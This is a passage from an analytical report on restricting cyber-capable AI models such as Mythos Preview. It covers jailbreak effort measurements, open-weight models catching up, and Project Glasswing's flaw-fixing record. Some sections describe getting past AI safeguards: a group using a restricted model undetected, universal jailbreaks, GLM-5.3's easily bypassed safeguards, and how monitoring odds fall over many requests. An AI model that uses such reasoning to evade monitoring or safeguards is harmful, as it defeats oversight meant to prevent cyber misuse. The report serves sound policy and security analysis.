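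The failure was less serious than LLaMA's, because nobody reported that the group had obtained the weights, and Anthropic could still shut off the route the group had used once it knew about it. But the group was still using the model two weeks after the announcement, so Anthropic's monitoring had not stopped them.

### How much effort safeguards withstand

Outsiders can also get past safeguards without stealing access if they find a jailbreak, a way to make a model answer requests it is meant to refuse. The most useful kind for an attacker is a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any forbidden request in a field. A developer can learn little about this danger from its own refusal rates, because most of the requests they count come from people who are not trying very hard to get past the safeguards.

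AISI has measured the effort needed to break the safeguards of leading models by timing its specialists' attempts. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For two models released six months apart, the specialists needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the later one's, roughly 40 times as long.

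Seven hours of expert work would deter most casual users, but not a government or a well-funded gang. The comparison covers two models and one subject, and developers have since replaced both their models and their safeguards, so we can't use it to estimate how long an expert would need to bypass the safeguards on Fable or Astra. Safeguards against biological misuse may also be easier to strengthen than those for cybersecurity, because far more people have legitimate reasons to ask dangerous-sounding questions about cybersecurity.

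An attacker faces some difficulties that an official tester may not. The developer might close the attacker's account before they finish, or notice the jailbreak and block it, so that the next attack requires a new one. But someone who finds a jailbreak can share it, and until the developer responds, others can use it without repeating the hours of work it took to find.

### Making misuse slow and risky

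Determined people get past each of these controls, but a developer can realistically hope to make misuse harder and more likely to be noticed. Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* relays Bloomberg's account that the people who reached Mythos Preview avoided cybersecurity tasks, partly because they only wanted to play with a new model and partly because such tasks might have alerted Anthropic. Monitoring therefore appears to have influenced what they did, even though it failed to keep them out. A more determined group might have attempted those tasks anyway.

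Monitoring works better against long intrusions, which take many steps, than against a short question about a dangerous substance. If the company had a 5 percent chance of noticing each suspicious request and closing the account, an attacker who needed 50 requests would have only about an 8 percent chance of completing them all (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). Someone who needed a single answer would get it 95 percent of the time. These numbers only illustrate the difference, because real requests are not independent and a skilled attacker would learn which ones attract attention.

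Detection also works better when combined with identity checks. A ban delays an attacker by only two minutes if a new account takes two minutes to open. When an account requires a verified identity, a hardware key and a separate approval, a banned attacker has to obtain all of these again, and each new application gives the developer another chance to recognise the same person.

In November 2026, OpenAI said it was seeing more attempts to misuse its models, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Better monitoring might account for some of the increase, but attackers evidently still think the models are worth trying to misuse. How hard they try depends partly on how good the open-weight alternatives are.

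## How soon do others reach the same capability?

Once attackers can download a model nearly as good as a restricted one, the restriction does little to hinder them. In 2026, several organisations measured how long it takes for such a model to appear, and their estimates for hacking range from about four to seven months. By comparison, two years passed before anyone could freely download a model of GPT-3's size.

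### Measuring a lag

Testers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by giving them the same tasks, finding the earliest closed model that did about as well, and counting the time between the two releases. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on this index. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that Google released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

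The estimated lag depends on which closed model is treated as Kimi K2.6's equal. OpenAI's GPT-5, at 150.0, is slightly closer to it in score but came out in August 2025, so using GPT-5 would give a lag of more than eight months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which covers both closed models and several later ones. An estimate of the lag for any single model can therefore easily be off by months.

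An average over several models is steadier than a comparison of single models. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) calculated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average at three months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluated GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) rated it level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in general ability and with Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in hacking. Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had estimated that another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier overall.

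AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only cyber skills, reports that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those the British institute tested through most of 2025. Estimates for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, came in the autumn. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives the US institute's figure of around four months, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months on a separate cyber-skills index.

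| Who measured it, and when | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the leaders | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | Models released from January to September | 6 to 10 months |
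| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Another common figure is the lag between Chinese and American models, which Epoch AI found had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open-weight, so a defender can't use this lag to tell when a capability will become available to download.

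### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap between models depends heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI's scores were 91.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 92.9 percent for Mythos Preview. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, the scores were 41.7 and 80.1. Most strong models now do well on the science questions, so those scores can't distinguish leaders from followers. Developers may also have trained on public tests, deliberately or by accident. Both problems make followers look closer than they are, and may partly explain why some estimates of the general lag are half as long as others.

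AISI found a smaller lag on short tasks than on long attacks. It gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks that each test a single skill, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse, falling short of a mid-sized Claude model released seven months before it.

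Small weaknesses add up over a long attack. Suppose a leading model completes each step 98 percent of the time and a follower 95 percent. On single steps they look almost the same. If all 32 steps of an attack must succeed, the leader finishes about 52 percent of its attempts (0.98³²) and the follower about 19 percent (0.95³²). A real model can retry a step, which reduces this effect. But it also has to remember what it has done and choose what to do next, and short tasks barely test either ability.

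AISI considers its evidence from long attacks weaker because it has far fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job. Someone else could fix the second problem with a better harness, so the difference matters for forecasting. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

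The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out and grows until the next such release. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on AISI's short tasks in mid-June, so someone still using it in mid-August had the skills of a closed model about six months old. Attackers who don't switch to each new model will be further behind than the published estimates suggest.

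AISI warned against using its July result to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A new model from Z.ai soon provided a test of whether they would.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic expected other companies to develop models of the same class within six to twelve months. In less than a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model, matched Mythos on AISI's short tests.

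Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, during which only selected security partners could use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets nearly anyone use and alter them. That puts the weights' release at about 28 August, roughly 143 days, or a little under five months, after Anthropic's announcement.

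This interval measures the lag only if GLM-5.3 can do what Mythos Preview can. Anthropic's researchers think the two models are roughly equal, at least in writing attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared how often each model turned a software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14 percent). If the attempts were independent, the difference could easily be chance, since its margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

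Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its assessment of GLM-5.3 needs some care. Saying that a rival's free model is nearly as good as its own doesn't usually win a company customers, which gave Anthropic a reason to understate the model's ability. But Anthropic also had a reason to overstate it, because it had predicted that this capability would spread and had justified its own restrictions partly on that ground. Neither interest gives much reason to dismiss the numbers.

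Four months before, the two companies' models had been far apart. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview managed to run arbitrary code through 21 of 41 flaws in ExploitBench, a test built on known flaws in Chrome's V8 software. No other model tested the same way did this with any of the flaws. On CAISI's own version of ExploitBench, which also gives credit for partial progress, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. CAISI later gave Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the summer, 32 percent. Z.ai reports 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3. Scores from different testers are only roughly comparable, but this one would put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview's level in April.

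By August, though, Anthropic had a newer version of Mythos. Exame reports that Mythos 5 scored 78 percent on ExploitBench in the same comparison by Z.ai. But GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym, which tests whether models can locate and confirm known flaws in source code. Nobody had independently checked these figures when Z.ai published them.

| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
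|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws) | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78% |
| Working attacks, out of 410 attempts | Anthropic | 12% | Mythos: 14% |
| Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a separate and not identical test |

Irregular's result is the least favorable to GLM-5.3. The model completed three of 13 scenarios, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, but Astra completed nearly every scenario it attempted. Because Astra came out in September, this shows a large gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed model of the autumn, but is little evidence of how far GLM-5.3 was from the Mythos of April. The pattern fits AISI's finding that followers look weakest on long attacks, though some of Irregular's scenarios may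 have been harder than others.

The published estimates of GLM-5.3's lag also have different implications for whether it caught up with Mythos Preview. Counted back from GLM-5.3's August launch, a lag of four months reaches mid-April, just after Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months reaches January or February, when the best closed models were weaker. If Epoch did count back from the launch, its estimate implies that GLM-5.3 had not reached Mythos Preview's level overall. The difference between short and long tasks can't fully explain the gap between the estimates, because Epoch built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well models write attacks.

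The 143 days are therefore best read as a minimum lag. They are a fair estimate for writing attacks from known flaws, since three sets of results put GLM-5.3 near Mythos Preview on that task. The lag was probably longer for carrying out a long intrusion without help, but no published test has compared the two models closely enough to show how much longer.

### What finding a flaw proves

Some people argued that open models had caught up with Mythos well before August. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, points to Aisle, a Czech security company that used a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness to reproduce Mythos's results in finding flaws. He concludes that there is nothing magic about the frontier models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June Aisle, which sells its own system, claimed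 that the system was outperforming Mythos in several tests.

TheZvi, in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense*, objects that many models can identify a flaw if somebody points them at the right code and gives them enough resources. Mythos stood out because it could search widely without being told where to look, and then combine several unrelated flaws into a complete attack. He thought GLM-5.2, the model he was writing about, could do nothing comparable at the same level of difficulty.

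The two disagree mainly about what to compare. TheZvi is right that spotting flaws is too easy a test of what a model can do alone. An attacker, however, can use any software that helps, including a harness that decides where to look. Even then, finding a possible flaw is only the first step. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that models produced 759 crashes in the CyberGym research, and that people checked these and found nine previously unknown flaws. The ExploitBench results from May suggest that harnesses had not closed the gap in building attacks by then. Only one model besides Mythos Preview gained full control on the public scoreboard, and it did so for 2 of the 41 flaws with the help of a proprietary harness.

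By November, open-weight models with good harnesses were doing much better. Infosecurity Magazine describes a test by the Israeli company A Security, which ran seven models in its own four-agent hacking system. The company generated new web applications for the test, each with 14 planted flaws, so no model could have seen them in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent, a difference of one flaw in 14. The five closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, did no better than GLM-5.3. The system also gave each model the same 100 leads to investigate, which is the kind of help TheZvi had in mind. The test did not include Mythos or any other Anthropic model.

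A test by the company Vals, which Wired reported in the same month, did include a restricted model. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes the test's two scenarios, both on simulated company networks. In one, the model entered through a public website, and in the other, it had to break into one company to reach another's network. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the tasks on average, compared with 81 percent for OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6-Sol, another OpenAI model.

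The eight-percentage-point gap in the Vals test is much smaller than the gap Irregular found between GLM-5.3 and Astra. The models in the Vals test were following multi-stage instructions, which may have spared them some of the planning that weaker models fail at. Approved customers now seem to have only a modest advantage over an attacker who can write such instructions. A novice who needs the model to plan the whole attack would still be much worse off with an open-weight model.

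### How a capability spreads

Other companies reached the same capability as Mythos without anyone stealing the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is far too little time to copy a model of that size, so OpenAI must already have been developing its own. Both companies had been making their models better at programming, which also made them better at hacking. Independent discovery like this is common when several firms pursue the same general goal, and one firm's access controls cannot prevent it.

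Falling costs let more companies match a capability, including some that could not have afforded to develop it first. Computing for AI gets cheaper as chips improve, and better training methods get more out of the same chips. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 21 septillion calculations (2.1 × 10²⁵) to train and scored about 126. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took about a fifth as many and scored 146. Running a model has also become cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card reach a given level of frontier performance within a year.

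Published work saves later developers from repeating experiments. OpenAI kept secret how it trained o1, its 2024 model that reasons at length before answering. In January 2025 DeepSeek released an open-weight rival, R1, with a paper on how it had trained the model, and other developers could build on its method. Even without a paper, competitors learn from an announcement that a goal is achievable and worth paying for.

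Developers who start from an open-weight model can skip most of the expensive work. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributed all of its gains to further training. That training included practice at cyber tasks in controlled environments. The step took less than two months, counting from one launch to the next. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 in June, so another company with enough computers and expertise could have attempted the same thing without building a large model of its own.

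Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, gives a developer some of the results of expensive training for the price of querying the other model. American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale without permission. A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued that such copies look comparable on selected benchmarks but don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, and gave GLM-5.1's hacking skills as a counterexample.

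Restricting access makes distillation harder, because a rival can hardly collect millions of answers from a model that only about 50 vetted organisations may use. A model on general sale, such as Opus 4.6, offers many more opportunities. The protection weakens when the developer sells a model of the same class, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It then depends on whether the developer can recognise customers who are collecting answers for distillation.

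Leaks are the quickest route of all. LLaMA's weights were public within a week, but nobody has reported a leak of Mythos's.

Of these channels, restricting a model affects only distillation and leaks. A company that perfectly guards its weights and monitors its customers can still expect rivals to catch up. Keeping its methods completely secret would slow rivals further, but it would also keep outside researchers from learning about the dangers.

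### What slowed the spread of GPT-3

Ben Cottier studied an earlier case in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), written for the research group Rethink Priorities. He examined what developers had needed to build nine models that resembled GPT-3. The main obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by a shortage of engineers who could train such large models. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities, free or subsidised computing and open-source software helped these developers. Cottier found that capabilities spread more through research that built on published results than through attempts to copy GPT-3 exactly.

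Lack of money holds back today's followers less than it did the volunteers who wanted an open GPT-3. Z.ai went public in January 2026, and CAISI reports that investors valued it at about $65 billion by July 2026, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Such a company can raise money for computing far more easily than volunteers can. Expertise has spread too, since several Chinese companies now train models close to the frontier. Chips may still be a constraint. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacks the most advanced chips and that American companies have most of the chips and data.

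### Why leaders stay ahead

Cheaper training helps the leading AI developers as well as those behind them. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown model this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), defining compute efficiency as the performance a developer can get for a given investment in computing. As efficiency rises, more developers can afford to reach any fixed level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level with the same budget (the performance effect). Because the performance effect also benefits the developers with the largest budgets, they tend to reach new capabilities first, even as old ones spread.

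Suppose a leader spends ten times as much on training as a follower, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). If the leader has kept spending at the same rate, it is still 2.1 years ahead by then. In this simple model, the lag stays constant as long as the ratio between the budgets does.

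Lags of four to seven months are much shorter than this example would predict. If costs fell at the same rate, a four-month lag would mean that the leader spent only about 1.4 times as much as the follower. But the differences in computing appear to be larger. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if the true figure were a third as large, costs would have had to fall more than tenfold a year to explain the result. Followers are therefore probably saving money in other ways, by learning from published methods and from the leaders' outputs. Some of the apparent catching up may also come from training towards the tests.

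Pilz, Heim and Brown's model suggests that a leading developer can give defenders a head start of several months with each new capability by restricting access to it, for as long as the developer stays ahead. How much this helps depends on whether an attacker needs the best model or only a good enough one. When attackers and defenders search the same program for flaws, the side with the better model has an advantage, so defenders with early access may keep finding flaws first. But some attacks require only a fixed level of skill, and a better model doesn't help defenders against these unless they use it to remove the opportunity for the attack.

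GLM-5.3 has already reached that level for at least one kind of attack. In October, Epoch AI reported that the model had developed working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop and needed only one click from the victim. The model's safeguards are also easy to bypass. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tried.

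## What did the head start from Claude Mythos Preview achieve?

GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls such a gap an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that trying to stop a capability from spreading is a losing strategy, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance keeps falling. But the first models to reach that level are expensive and few companies can build them, so society gets some warning, which she says it should use to prepare for when the capability is common.

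*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out what that preparation might involve. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability, given how far it has spread. Society can make harmful use less likely, defend against it, or repair the damage afterwards. Responses to hacking might include prosecuting people who sell stolen passwords, fixing software before anyone attacks it, and keeping backups so that a hospital can restore its records.

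On either account, delay helps only if people build protection in the meantime. A column in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors an unwinnable battle and says governments should prepare for a time when everyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 at their desk. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview with defenders, was an attempt to use the delay for one kind of protection, repairing widely used software.

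### Finding flaws before attackers could

In the weeks before 7 April 2026, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, the software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Maintainers had fixed these OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the time Anthropic announced the project.

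Anthropic offered the launch partners and roughly 40 other organisations up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also donated $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners could use the credits to search for flaws and write fixes, but not to pay volunteers to read bug reports.

Anthropic soon moved some of its effort towards repair. When it admitted about 150 more organisations in June, it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them and getting the fixes to users. In August it committed another $35 million in credits to open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). It also began giving business customers the results of code scans by Mythos 5, but not direct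 access to the model. In October it moved Glasswing's members into one tier of a broader programme for vetted security professionals.

The head start varied among these organisations. Many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so they had longer than the public dates suggest. Those that joined in June had less than three months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

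### From a suspected flaw to a repaired computer

Finding a software flaw protects people only after someone confirms that it is real and tells the maintainers, the maintainers write a fix, and users install it.

Much of what Glasswing's partners did is hard to see from outside, because a company can search and repair its own software without announcing it. Anthropic reported on 22 May that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. One bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

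Anthropic did not say how many flaws its partners had fixed. It pointed to indirect signs, such as a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks with over five times the usual number of patches. It also did not say who had rated the severity of the 10,000 flaws. In Anthropic's separate search of open-source software, reviewers agreed with the model's rating of high or critical in only 62 percent of the cases they checked. If the model also rated the 10,000 flaws, and overrated them as often, the number of serious flaws would be closer to 6,000.

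The open-source search is easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard showing how many findings have reached each stage. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects by May. The dashboard's totals cover findings by all Claude models since November 2025, so they overstate what Mythos Preview contributed.

| Stage | Open-source findings by 2 November 2026 | What the number leaves open |
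|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude | 37,966 | How many are real |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | Whether the rest are as reliable |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | How many the maintainers will think worth fixing |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | How many are false alarms, since 3,225 went out without outside review |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | Whether the maintainers agree with the report |
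| Fixed by maintainers | 629 | Whether users have the fix |
| Fix installed by users | No figure | Everything |

Outside firms have reviewed about one in six findings and confirmed 94 percent of those. Anthropic sends them the most serious findings first, so the rate may not be the same for the other 31,590. Maintainers had received only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings through this process. Some of the others were bugs that someone had already reported, but Anthropic says many are real and that it lacked the capacity to report them.

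By 2 November, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that in May they had fixed 97 of 1,596, or about one in 16. But the number of unfixed flaws grew, because between 22 May and 2 November Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and recorded about three fixes. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. The actual backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong or describe trivial bugs, and Anthropic thinks it misses some unannounced fixes.

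Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that repair their own code have fixed flaws faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that used the publicly available Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, more than three times the number of open-source fixes on the dashboard in November. The comparison doesn't account for how serious the flaws were, but it suggests that having staff to make repairs matters at least as much as having the restricted model.

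### The dispute over the number of fixes

Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. Garrity took his figure from Anthropic's ledger, which lists findings individually. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the ledger with the dashboard and explains that 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed". The dashboard's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

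The choice of figure changes the trend as well as the total. Garrity points out that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November. His earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), puts the dashboard's count of fixes at 421 at the start of that period. By this broader measure, maintainers fixed about 200 more flaws in the same two months, so repair was slow but had not stalled.

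Garrity also thinks the ledger's 1,654 duplicates show that other people are finding the flaws first while Anthropic delays reporting them. This looks like a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. He also found 18 flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for his concern.

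VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in this subject, as Anthropic does. The maintainers have less reason to take either side. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May he received five findings that Mythos Preview had presented as confirmed. After hours of checking, his team confirmed one low-severity flaw. By early November he had received 45 more reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 that were public, curl had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and not yet decided on nine.

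Curl's maintainers had therefore rejected about three quarters of the reports they had judged, whereas the outside firms rejected 6 percent of theirs. One reason is that curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so few serious flaws remain. Another is that in October Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanner whose results they check themselves. The two rates also measure different things, because the firms accept a real bug even if the maintainer doesn't plan to fix it. Maintainers also rate flaws as less severe than Claude does. Among the flaws for which the ledger showed both ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way.

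These disagreements slow down repairs. Every report of a flaw that turns out to be harmless takes time that a maintainer could have spent fixing a dangerous one. curl was getting too many reports from all sources, so since 26 October it has accepted those of low and medium severity only in public, where attackers can read them too.

### Patching times and the five months available

Software companies conventionally keep a new flaw secret for 90 days after its discovery or, if a fix comes out sooner, for about 45 days after the fix. Anthropic's announcement came 143 days before the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which was enough time for roughly one such cycle. If a maintainer received a report on 7 April and took the full 90 days to write a fix, users had 53 days to install it before the weights were released. If the report arrived on 22 May and the fix took just as long, users had eight days.

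Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The average probably covers only flaws that already had a fix. If so, it leaves out the slowest cases and makes repair look quicker than it was.

Around the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, maintainers had fixed about 421 of the open-source flaws, and the ledger listed more than 2,000 others as reported but not yet fixed. Attackers could have downloaded the model and used it to look for those unfixed flaws. Nobody knows how many of them GLM-5.3 could find, or how many would be worth using in an attack.

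The largest gap in the record is the lack of data on whether people installed the fixes. A bank may have to test an update before installing it on its payment systems, and some devices never receive updates. A fix can also increase the danger to people who haven't installed it, because an attacker can study the change to learn what was wrong. GLM-5.3 wrote attacks on Firefox from security fixes that had not yet reached users, so attackers can now exploit a flaw during the month its fix might take to reach everyone.

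Some protection doesn't depend on fixing each flaw. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised organisations to install updates regularly, limit who can access what, configure their systems securely and keep thorough logs. Anthropic gave similar advice and added multi-factor login, which requires more than a password. Toner's buffer is meant in large part for measures like these, which also work against attacks that involve no new flaw. Glasswing's statistics don't cover these measures, so they don't show whether or how much the measures have improved since April.

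### Did Anthropic overstate what Mythos Preview could do?

Several critics thought Mythos Preview was little better than models already on sale, in which case restricting it gave defenders little advantage. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He complained that almost none of the flaws found had a fix and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not explain. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction as "drama", according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*.

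*Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat the documents developers publish with a new model as advertising for customers and investors. It criticises the podcast host Rob Wiblin for repeating Anthropic's claims about Mythos with little analysis of his own. Wiblin had made an explainer video about the model days after its announcement. Asked later whether people had overstated the model's abilities, he put himself at "50/50" in Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

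Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to look for outside evidence. AISI had been testing the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded the trends in its earlier results. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and judged separately how well Mythos Preview found flaws and how well it developed exploits, the attacks that use those flaws.

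Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a clear advance in developing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the same trend. Some people had argued that the two models were equal and that GPT-5.5's release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of the comparisons behind this argument used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one the partners received, and that others used tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

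Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws entered in CVE, the standard public register, exceeded the 2025 level by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview was responsible, but Anthropic was paying for an enormous search at the same time, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security company Aisle reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Axios wrote in June that researchers could already find many such bugs without the most advanced models. Stenberg, whose project had already used several AI scanners, saw no evidence that Mythos found problems at a more advanced level than those scanners had.

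Mythos Preview may still have saved defenders work. Because it can write an exploit, it can often prove that a flaw is real before anyone reviews it. In the spring, before Stenberg rejected many of the later reports, both Cloudflare and curl's maintainers noticed that it raised few false alarms. Epoch AI also thought it judged severity better than earlier models, though Claude's ratings in the ledger were still far higher than the maintainers'.

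Glasswing's partners seem to have used the model mostly to find flaws, and its lead over public models at that task was uncertain. The restriction mattered more for keeping the model from attackers, who would have gained most from its ability to write exploits. Anthropic's announcement was exaggerated if read as a claim that only Mythos could find these bugs, but there is strong evidence that the model was a large advance in exploiting them.

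### Attacks since the capability spread

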